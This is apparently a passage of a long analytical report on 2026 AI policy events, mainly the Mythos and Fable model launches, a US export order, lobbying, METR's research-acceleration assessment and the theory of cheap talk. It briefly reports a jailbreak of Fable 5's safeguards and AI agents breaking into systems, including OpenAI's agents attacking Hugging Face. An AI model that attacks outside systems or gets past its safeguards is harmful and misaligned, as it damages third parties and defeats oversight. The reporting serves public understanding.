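Schneier reportedly advises AISLE, but the available evidence doesn't confirm this. His Harvard University biography, *Mr. Bruce Schneier*, lists several positions and does not mention the company, although such biographies are often incomplete. According to *AISLE*, a page about the company on an independent wiki, the company's homepage carries his praise for its work on OpenSSL. Even if he only endorsed the company, readers of his April posts would have wanted to know, since both posts cited AISLE's trial as evidence and neither mentioned any link.

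According to the same wiki, Stenberg had also endorsed AISLE, and curl uses its tools. AISLE (2026) says he later asked the company for a full security review, and it claims credit for 75% of the vulnerabilities fixed in curl's October release. These ties might make him favor AISLE over Anthropic, but his verdict on the five findings did not depend on his opinion of either company, and he published his reasons.

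Semgrep's commercial interests were mixed. It sells a product that competes with Anthropic's, yet its April test supported Anthropic against AISLE. It also found that combining a model with conventional scanning worked better than using a model alone. Semgrep called this result "not unwelcome", since it sells roughly that combination.

### Which claims held up

Anthropic's central claim, that Mythos Preview could find serious, previously unknown flaws in heavily tested software, was true. Mozilla's repairs and the outside reviews in May are strong evidence for it, and anyone can inspect the patched flaw in OpenBSD. The claim that the model was much better than its predecessors at writing exploits also held up well. Anthropic's own comparison was the most dramatic evidence for this, but AISI's network tests also supported it, and even Fort conceded it.

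Anthropic overstated the severity of the flaws it had found. Nearly a third of the real flaws that Mythos Preview rated high or critical turned out to be less serious, and one of the three examples in the announcement was not critical. Other AI tools were already finding such flaws in large numbers before April 7, though the press and the public had some reason to believe that only Mythos Preview could. Those tools later found some flaws that Mythos Preview had missed.

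In April, nobody outside the program could check the total number of flaws, the exploits for unpatched software or the stories about engineers without security training. The claim that AI models surpass all but the most skilled people was even harder to verify, because neither Anthropic nor AISI had published a direct contest between the model and human experts.

Anthropic's remaining claim was a forecast. In June it predicted that many other companies would have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months. OpenAI concluded on September 1 that its Astra model had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. OpenAI was only one company, but the danger had spread beyond Anthropic in less than 6 months. By October Anthropic was offering a newer Mythos model, with fewer restrictions on security work, to professionals who could show they qualified.

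## The US order to cut off Mythos 5 and Fable 5, June 2026

When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in April, it decided for itself who could use the model. In June the US government barred the company from giving foreigners access to two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic shut both down for everyone.

### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5 on June 9. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, the program for selected defenders. Fable 5 went to the public, with safeguards meant to block dangerous hacking requests.

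Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a way around some of those safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding on a call with White House officials about another subject. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day, adding that the hacking abilities of all the leading models worried him. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

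At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign national access to either model. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had turned both models off for all customers.

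Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing of new models and ruled out mandatory licensing. Lutnick relied on export law instead. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) calls this use of the law novel. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had advised companies that letting someone use software remotely is not an export. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the cutoff order.

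### How access returned

On June 26 a second letter allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign employees. More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained access, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on June 30, after 18 days, and customers could use it again on July 1.

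Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to powerful new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. It is unclear which of these changes officials had demanded.

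Meanwhile, two White House offices had asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the government's first such request before a launch. OpenAI gave the model to about 20 companies on June 26 but objected to the process becoming the norm. After more testing by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), OpenAI announced a general release for July 9. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given its approval, but a White House official replied that "no such permission is required or granted".

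### Where the accounts conflict

Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) on the night of June 12. The presidential adviser David Sacks gave his version the next day, and Tom's Hardware summarized it in *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Unnamed sources on both sides added details in Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) and its earlier report on the shutdown.

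| Point in dispute | Sacks and officials | Anthropic and sources close to it |
|---|---|---|
| The launch | Anthropic failed to honor the new executive order | The government explicitly approved the launch, or knew about it and did not object |
| Warning before the order | Officials spent hours on June 12 asking Anthropic to withdraw Fable | A 1 p.m. call set a 90-minute deadline and gave no details of the threat |
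| Anthropic's response | Chief executive Dario Amodei refused to fix the bypass or withdraw Fable | The company did not refuse to resolve the problem |
| The bypass | It gave access to a cyberweapon | It revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find |

Anthropic did decline to withdraw Fable. The model was still online when the letter arrived, and the company argued in a statement that a narrow jailbreak did not justify a recall. It is less clear that Anthropic refused to repair the safeguards. It may have disputed the urgency but been willing to work on a fix, which it had within 18 days. Anthropic's side has also described the launch inconsistently, as having explicit approval and as having drawn no objections, which is a weaker claim.

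Both sides agree that the bypass existed but disagree about how much it mattered. Anthropic reported that less capable models found the same flaws, and that all eight models it tried could reproduce the only attack demonstrated in Amazon's report. Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it. But Anthropic, which had a large stake in the dispute, had given her the report. Anthropic also said that CAISI's researchers considered both its old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic described their view accurately, it is the best evidence that the order was excessive, because CAISI is part of the department that issued it.

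In April, Anthropic had benefited from the view that Mythos Preview was dangerous, which made the company look advanced and responsible. By June it had the opposite interest, because the view that Fable was dangerous was keeping its product off the market. Fouchier similarly changed how he described his virus once alarm about it was blocking his paper. Anthropic's claims are easier to reconcile than his, because Fable had safeguards that Mythos Preview lacked.

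Amazon had mixed interests too. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, but it also sells access to rival models, as Fortune (2026) pointed out.

### What caused the order

The bypass is the best-documented cause of the order. An official told Axios that the Commerce Department acted after another company claimed to have jailbroken the model (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*), and Anthropic also understood the order as a response to that claim.

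But the bypass does not fully explain the order's terms. The order restricted foreigners, although an American criminal could have used the same technique. It also covered Mythos 5, which was available only to selected organizations and had fewer safeguards to get around. This suggests officials were also worried about access from abroad. Or they may have wanted both models offline and used the fastest legal means they had.

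Press reports suggest that officials were worried about foreign access before Fable's launch. Gizmodo's *The White House Was Reportedly Ready to Go After Claude Mythos* summarizes a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had shown officials a list of 111 organizations due to join Project Glasswing, then disclosed that about 50 more already had access. One was a South Korean telecom company that officials suspected of ties to China. *The Korean Telecom Giant at the Center of Anthropic’s Mythos Controversy* identifies it as SK Telecom, which denies any such ties. According to Herrera and Nolan, the *Post*, owned by Amazon's executive chairman, Jeff Bezos, also reported that the National Security Agency was pressing for export controls before Fable came out. The White House told Axios that it had already threatened Anthropic with such controls. A source close to Anthropic said it had cut off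 the telecom company without any threat.

According to Kim (2026), in *U.S. Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's 'Mythos'*, Reuters obtained a copy of Lutnick's letter and reported that it cited the risk of use by military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. A person close to Anthropic said the letter did not refer to China. Both could be right if Lutnick cited the rule on military intelligence, which applies to China and Russia, without naming either country. Fear of Chinese access was therefore part of the legal justification and probably part of the motive, but this does not establish that anyone in China had used the model. Albergotti (2026), in *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access*, reported that suspicion but could not say how officials had formed it, and Anthropic said officials never raised it when discussing Fable.

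The evidence that the June order was revenge for the Pentagon dispute is circumstantial. Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. In February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using the models, and in March the Pentagon declared the company a "supply chain risk". Sacks and a White House official denied any connection between the dispute and the order. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, wrote that he could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic" or extreme concern for national security.

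The government also intervened with OpenAI, which suggests that hostility toward Anthropic was not the only reason for the order. A source told Axios that the government had stepped in because GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability. Officials sent OpenAI a request rather than an order. That difference could reflect a grudge against Anthropic, but OpenAI had not yet launched its model and did what officials asked.

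Some critics thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself in April. The security researcher Peter Girnus wrote that if a company keeps describing its product as a munition, "eventually a government takes you at your word" (Kahn 2026, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*). One US official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they did not surpass the bar Mythos had set, and Sacks said Anthropic had itself lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon.

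But Mythos Preview's abilities were real, and the British government's institute had measured some of them. American officials would probably have learned of them without a public announcement, because Anthropic had an agreement with CAISI to test models before release. The April warning probably made the order easier to justify, but the bypass and the quarrel over foreign access better explain its timing.

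### What the order says about lobbying

In its June 12 statement, Anthropic repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a legal process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Instead, Anthropic received an order that the government did not publish at the time. The order named no other company, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 stayed on the market.

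The order came less than two weeks after Anthropic filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. During the ban, the forecasting firm FutureSearch's pessimistic estimate of the company's valuation was about $627 billion. That estimate was about $720 billion afterward, while the firm's middle estimate stayed around $1.1 trillion. Anthropic later warned in its prospectus that government actions could reduce its revenue and damage its reputation, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026).

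The order also hurt the about 200 organizations that had been using Mythos models to look for flaws, and foreign members of Project Glasswing were still waiting for access when Fable returned. Their loss was probably modest, since experts told Axios that most companies could find plenty of flaws with existing models (*Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks*). European politicians took the shutdown as a reason to depend less on American AI.

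These events suggest that raising alarm does not reliably get companies the rules they want, because they cannot control what officials do once persuaded that their products are dangerous.

Anthropic could still have hoped in April for rules that would burden its rivals more than itself, even though the outcome was bad for the company. Its likely expectations at the time are better evidence of its motive than the outcome is. It was already in open conflict with the administration, so alarming officials was a risky way to seek favorable treatment. But the warning also brought the company closer to government. Anthropic says it worked closely with officials as they developed the approach in the June 2 executive order.

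Anthropic also recovered some influence afterward. It began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, and called for strong rules that would apply equally to all leading developers. Semafor noted that most of Anthropic's earlier fights with the White House had improved its reputation among the engineers it wanted to hire. The order hurt Anthropic, but that doesn't show what the company wanted when it issued the warning.

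### Whether companies now tell governments less

*A warning from Amazon* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order could discourage AI companies from being open with the government. The events of June give companies some reason to be less open. Anthropic said at launch that no safeguards were likely to be perfect, and an official then complained that the company had known a jailbreak could happen and released the model anyway. Anthropic also lost officials' trust after telling them about the extra members of Project Glasswing. OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 to federal agencies and was then asked to hold it back.

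The order could also discourage outsiders from reporting problems, because a researcher may hesitate to send a report they expect will lead to millions of people losing access to a product. Herrera and Nolan quote an Amazon engineer who said colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched".

Judging by the public record, Anthropic and OpenAI have mostly remained candid about their models' dangers since June. Anthropic promised officials more information, and in July it disclosed its models' break-ins. OpenAI published its findings about Astra's hacking ability, even though officials had restricted GPT-5.6 for similar abilities. In October Anthropic told prospective investors that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). This warning is weaker evidence of candor, because companies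 list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

These disclosures do not rule out a chilling effect, because nobody can count the warnings that companies chose not to give. Some of the disclosures also had other causes. For example, Anthropic searched its own records after OpenAI's admission about Hugging Face. The press revealed Meta's break-in, but the company may have kept quiet because it feared lawsuits or embarrassment rather than an export order.

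Companies may have learned to tell the government more in private before they tell the public. One person familiar with the order called it "a de-facto licensing regime" and told Axios that "companies will not screw with the White House". OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington while CAISI tested GPT-5.6, and Anthropic promised to show officials its reports on misuse before publishing them. Officials would hear of dangers sooner this way, but they could also press a company to change or delay what it publishes.

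## Calls for regulation and a slowdown before the stock listings, 2025 and 2026

Anthropic had been requesting a different kind of regulation from the order that took Fable 5 offline. Anthropic and OpenAI had told legislators for years which rules they wanted, and their records differ more than their similar warnings in the autumn of 2026 suggest.

### What the companies backed

In 2023 Sam Altman of OpenAI told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most powerful AI models. In May 2025 he told another committee that requiring government approval before a release would be "disastrous". By September 2026 he was again calling for regulation and for independent tests before release. Anthropic's position changed less, as the two companies' responses to the main proposals show.

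| Proposal | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 1047 (2024; the governor vetoed it) | Asked for changes, then said the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Opposed it |
| Ten-year freeze on state AI laws (2025; the Senate rejected it) | Opposed it | Had asked for federal rules that would override state ones |
| California's SB 53 (2025; now law) | Endorsed it before the final vote | Asked the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead |
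| New York's RAISE Act (2025; now law) | Expressed support but wanted a federal law | Expressed support but wanted a federal law |

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported about $3 million of federal lobbying for 2025, compared with about $26 million for Meta. Larger sums went into elections. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political group with more than $100 million in commitments. It favors light national rules over state laws, and its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act. Brockman used his own money to help fund the campaign against Bores, although OpenAI had said it supported the act. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

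In the summer of 2026, nearly every major technology company signed a letter urging the government to protect open models, according to The AI Daily Brief. OpenAI signed after a short delay, but Anthropic did not. Days later, both companies endorsed another letter, in which more than 1,100 AI workers asked the United States to help pace AI development.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle described how moral and commercial interests can support the same rule, using the example of a ban on Sunday alcohol sales. Baptists support the ban because they think drinking is wrong, and this gives politicians a respectable reason to vote for it. Bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally, have a financial reason to help the ban along because their legal competitors have to close for the day. The two groups don't need to meet or like each other.

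Yandle's account also helps explain the form that rules take. A law that stopped people from drinking on Sundays would please the Baptists but ruin the bootleggers' best day, so the bootleggers want a ban on sales only. Economists often cite the American clean air rules of 1977, which in effect made new power plants install sulfur-removal equipment even if they burned cleaner coal. Environmentalists wanted less pollution, and producers of high-sulfur coal wanted to keep their customers. A simple limit on emissions would have let power companies switch to cleaner coal.

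In 2023 Marc Andreessen, a founder of Andreessen Horowitz, applied the idea to AI. He described the heads of AI companies as bootleggers who would profit if regulation protected them from startups and free software. His firm invests in AI startups, so he had a financial interest in the argument too.

Some researchers at an AI company may fear catastrophe while its shareholders hope for less competition, and its chief executive may do both. Proof that a company would profit from a rule is therefore mainly a reason to read the rule closely and see who would pay for it.

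### Whom the rules would burden

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He was responding to an essay in which Jack Clark described his own fears of AI. Sacks also blamed Anthropic for a rush of state laws that he said was hurting startups.

Regulation can burden small companies more than large ones. If complying with a law costs $5 million a year, a company with $100 million in revenue loses 5% of it, and a company with $50 billion loses 0.01%. But the main duties in SB 53 apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, as Anthropic pointed out in its reply to Sacks, so the smaller company in this example would pay nothing. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked lawmakers to spare smaller companies that are not working at the frontier.

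Some of Anthropic's other positions are also odd for a company seeking protection. Companies that want favorable rules usually ask for one national law that overrides stricter state laws, and for immunity from lawsuits if they comply. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei rejecting both in November 2026. He wanted states to be free to go further than federal law in most areas, and courts to hold companies liable even if they had followed the rules.

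The charge is more plausible if the companies harmed are large competitors instead of startups. Anthropic already publishes a safety framework and admits outside evaluators, so a law requiring both would burden it less than a rival that does neither. Limits on open models would hurt companies that give their models away, and the export controls Anthropic supports would hurt Chinese developers. A slowdown that bound every developer could also preserve their current ranking, in which Anthropic is near the top. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

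He also acknowledged that some kinds of coordination are legally difficult and would need government support. Competition law normally prohibits rivals from agreeing to improve their products more slowly, because that would harm customers. A government-backed slowdown could be justified if the danger is real, but it would be convenient for the companies either way. This is the part of Anthropic's program that best fits Yandle's account.

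### The warnings of June and September

In June 2026 Anthropic published "When AI builds itself", a paper about models that help to create their successors. According to Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the company proposed a global mechanism for slowing or pausing development but gave few details. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told the magazine he did not think the call was genuine. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, pointed out that within the same two weeks OpenAI and Anthropic both issued warnings, released their most powerful models yet and filed confidentially to sell shares to the public.

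By early September, Anthropic and OpenAI had also revealed pauses in training. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had stopped training some unreleased models for several weeks after the break-ins it disclosed that summer. OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models.

On September 8, Jacob Coxon announced that he was resigning from Anthropic. He was 27 and had worked on pretraining at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years. In the first of seven posts, he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing toward "self-improving superintelligence", meaning AI that surpasses people and keeps making itself more capable. Five days later, paddo (*I Agree With Jacob*, 2026) put the thread at 169 million views, 28 times as many as the 2024 resignation announcement of Jan Leike, who had led safety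 research at OpenAI. Coxon's colleagues called his account "broadly accurate", and Amodei replied that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed.

That was an unusual answer to an employee who had just accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Amodei agreed about the danger, which turned an attack on Anthropic into support for what he was about to propose. But he kept building AI, so Coxon's main complaint still stood. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) noted that Anthropic had earlier dropped a pledge to halt development if it could not control the risks.

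Amodei (2026) published his proposal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, that weekend. He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over computers across the whole internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Readers will be able to judge this forecast by September 2027.

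His plan had three steps.

- Each leading company would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Anthropic committed itself to this immediately and asked governments to require it of the others.
- Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress.
- Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

Amodei wanted companies to pace development, not halt it, taking enough time to make each model safe and to let outsiders confirm that they had. Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed the essay, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously, according to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario’s Precalculatedly Abortive “AI Slowdown”*. On September 23 Altman attended a UN Security Council meeting on AI, while he and Amodei were pressing their case in essays, posts and speeches.

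In an Associated Press article that ABC News carried on September 27, experts and former government evaluators said the companies appeared to be seeking public favor and trying to set the terms of their own oversight. The reporter, Garance Burke, wrote that the companies had used Coxon's post to present themselves as the cautious leaders of the market shortly before seeking money from investors. OpenAI's representatives said they had discussed a pause with Anthropic and Google, and that the industry needed independent auditors if the government would not regulate it.

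The article is good evidence that the warnings were useful to the companies, but its evidence about motive is mostly timing. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that many recruits joined the company because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says this makes other companies more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top" and says it sometimes works with customers too. By his account, a reputation for caution helps Anthropic compete, and he regards this as the way to make the whole industry safer.

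### What Anthropic told investors

The prospectus Anthropic filed on October 26 had a different emphasis. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, found that the company warned of existential risk only briefly and treated alignment problems mostly as ordinary ones. By his reading, it told investors that it would let evaluators in but would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did. He also found that its core business plan was "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that it expected to lose to its rivals if it failed to do so.

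In September Amodei had named this same process as his first reason for slowing down. The two documents do not quite contradict each other, since a company can believe that a race is dangerous, want everyone to slow down and still intend to win if nobody does. But someone who read only the essay would not have learned how much Anthropic's future income depended on the process Amodei was warning about.

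It also makes a finding about AI-assisted research an unusually direct advertisement. A model's hacking ability earns money only after someone turns it into a product, but a developer whose research is speeding up can expect better products of every kind.

On November 10, nine days before its shares began trading, Anthropic amended its prospectus to report that it had met the threshold for AI-accelerated research in its safety policy. Either observed or expected acceleration can meet this threshold. Anthropic said it was relying on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is more credible than a blog post because securities law gives a company strong reason to be accurate in a prospectus. The law also gives the company reason to choose the most cautious wording that is true, and by then outside evidence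 supported a stronger statement.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evidence came from METR, which had also investigated OpenAI's agents. Its staff worked at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on models, computing power and staffing. METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5.

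METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on tasks with a clear definition of success. The main measurement used an index that combines many tests into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

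Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later rise look steeper than it was. Or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were close to 1.3 or 3.

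METR tentatively guessed that AI itself caused about 80% of the acceleration. If the pace doubled and AI supplied 80% of the increase, the pace would have risen to about 1.2 times the old rate without AI's help. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that the researchers were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change, and that they saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration in the next year.

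Outsiders cannot check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". A company might do this because it feared a race or because it wanted to protect trade secrets, so the redactions reveal little about which concern mattered more. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggested that Congress demand the full report, which would let legislators judge it without giving it to Anthropic's rivals.

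METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models. Anthropic also controlled METR's access and the redactions, so its finding was not independent confirmation. But Mowshowitz observes that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes the finding easier to believe.

The assessment also revealed that Anthropic had described its progress more mildly in public than in private. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares two versions of the company's August risk report. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, though it said the overall speedup could plausibly have exceeded two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the report's leading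 indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

The difference is small, and the public sentence was defensible, but the choice fits poorly with the theory that companies exaggerate danger to attract investors. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, yet it published the less impressive number. A faster pace would have pleased investors, but it would also have brought the company closer to its own threshold and the obligations that come with it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, read her colleagues' assessment and wrote that it looked as if Anthropic had crossed it. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said that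 it had met the threshold, but it based this on expectation.

### Critics on both sides

President Trump called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" meant to help China. The China argument has some force, since Amodei himself says that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. The word "hoax" is harder to defend, because Hugging Face had published its own evidence of the attack by OpenAI's agents, and in June Trump's own administration had treated Anthropic's models as dangerous enough to keep from every foreigner. The White House also didn't reject the whole program. Its accord on superintelligence, which Amodei later cited, recommended steps similar to his embedded evaluators.

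Other critics thought the companies were doing far too little. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, welcomed Amodei's admission that commercial pressure makes the risks worse but observed that he was "not concerned enough to delay the Anthropic IPO". By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion, but had committed to spending about $800 billion on computing. It could probably have delayed the IPO by some months, but not indefinitely if it meant to keep those commitments.

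Karpf also objected to Amodei's comparison between METR and the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Banks listen to these supervisors because the government can punish them, a power METR lacks. Amodei partly met this objection in his second essay, published on November 30, by proposing a law that would let the government block a model's release, as well as its training or use inside the company, through a defined administrative process. Five months earlier, the government had used a cruder form of that power against Anthropic, which would have given a company that only wanted favorable rules good reason to stop asking for such a law.

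Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favors pausing AI research as soon as possible, had a more basic disagreement with Amodei. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress. He argues that a domestic slowdown cannot be enough because the American lead over China is much shorter than that. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, although he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

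### A delay of six weeks

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He wrote that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the learned numbers that someone would need to steal to copy it (reproduced in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). No incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

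This went further than the prospectus, which Mowshowitz read as ruling out slowing down unilaterally. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If he is right, the delay is a costly signal, meaning an act that would not benefit the company if the claim behind it were false.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), another Associated Press story, reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% that day, less than two weeks after a listing that had raised $81 billion. One day's trading in a new stock is poor evidence of what investors thought of the delay, and the shares may have risen for other reasons. But the rise makes it harder to argue that caution was reducing investors' confidence in the company.

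The delay may also have set Anthropic back by less than six weeks. Anthropic had not stopped its other research, so it could keep improving its methods and start in January with a better plan for training the model. For the same reason, the benefit to safety may be small. The model from Lifland's group predicts that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland considers a slight underestimate. He thought more of another commitment in the essay, an experiment in which Anthropic would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to develop more capable ones. If the company kept this up as AI took over more of the research, his group's model predicts that it would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks.

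## How much a warning from an interested company is worth as evidence

When Amodei wrote that AI was speeding up its own development, most readers could not inspect the evidence, and they knew that Anthropic might gain if they believed him. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s. They have found that how much a reader can learn from an interested party depends on whether the party gives something up by making the claim and whether anyone can check it.

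### Claims that cost nothing to make

Economists call a claim cheap talk if the speaker gives up nothing by making it and nobody can verify it. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) modeled an informed sender who makes such a claim to a receiver, who then decides what to do. They found that the sender can convey only a rough range of values, and that the claim can carry more information when the two sides want similar things.

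In an invented example, a model's danger lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The government wants its response to match the danger, but the company always wants a response 0.1 stronger. If the government believed exact figures, a company whose model had a danger of 0.3 would report 0.4, so the government can't believe them.

The government can still believe the company if the company only chooses between two words. Suppose the company says "low" when the danger is below 0.3 and "high" when it is above. The government responds with the middle of each range, 0.15 or 0.65. When the danger is exactly 0.3, the company wants a response of 0.4, which is equally far from both, so it gains nothing by switching words. Below 0.3 it prefers the response to "low", and above 0.3 it prefers the response to "high".

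The equations in Wolitzky's *Lecture 4* (MIT, 2024) imply that the dividing line between "low" and "high" danger is at 0.5 minus twice the company's bias. Once the bias reaches 0.25, the line is at zero and the company can't say anything believable. With a bias of 0.1, "low" narrows the danger to a range of 0.3, while "high" leaves a range of 0.7, so a company that gains from alarm tells readers more when it reassures them.

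Wolitzky describes another case, in which a seller has two products and the customer will buy at most one. The customer can believe the seller about which product is better, because the seller earns the same from either. By the same reasoning, a company that gained equally from every kind of alarm could credibly say that its model was more dangerous at hacking than at biology. But hacking ability helps to sell security tools, while there is no similar market for the ability to design a pathogen, so the company may gain more from alarm about hacking.

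The theory fits AI companies imperfectly. It assumes that readers know the direction of the sender's bias, which they need to know to correct for it. But Anthropic benefited from alarm about Mythos Preview in April 2026 and from reassurance about Fable 5 in June, so readers may not know which way it is biased in a given case.

A warning can also hurt the company that issues it, by prompting a government order or, if the warning is false, by damaging the company's reputation. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, found that when lying carries some penalty, senders still exaggerate, and listeners expect this and discount what they hear. Readers will therefore discount an honest company's accurate claims too. In Kartik's model, listeners can tell the milder cases apart, but senders report the most serious ones alike, at the top of the scale. A label such as "too dangerous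 to release" could similarly cover models that differ greatly in how dangerous they are.

Real listeners may be more trusting than the theory assumes. *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) reports experiments in which receivers relied on senders' messages more than the theory predicts. Their trust was partly justified, because the messages were also more truthful than predicted.

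### Facts that readers can check

A company's warning is better evidence when the company can hide facts but can't misstate them. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, described a salesman in this position and showed that buyers can get him to reveal everything by assuming the worst about whatever he leaves out. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, reached the same result independently.

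Suppose five AI developers have safeguards that deserve grades from 1 to 5, and each can prove its grade for free. If all of them stay silent, customers assume the average grade, 3, so the developers with grades 4 and 5 publish theirs. Customers then expect an average of 2 from the silent companies, so the developer with grade 3 publishes too. The developer with grade 2 follows, and customers can infer that the last silent company has grade 1.

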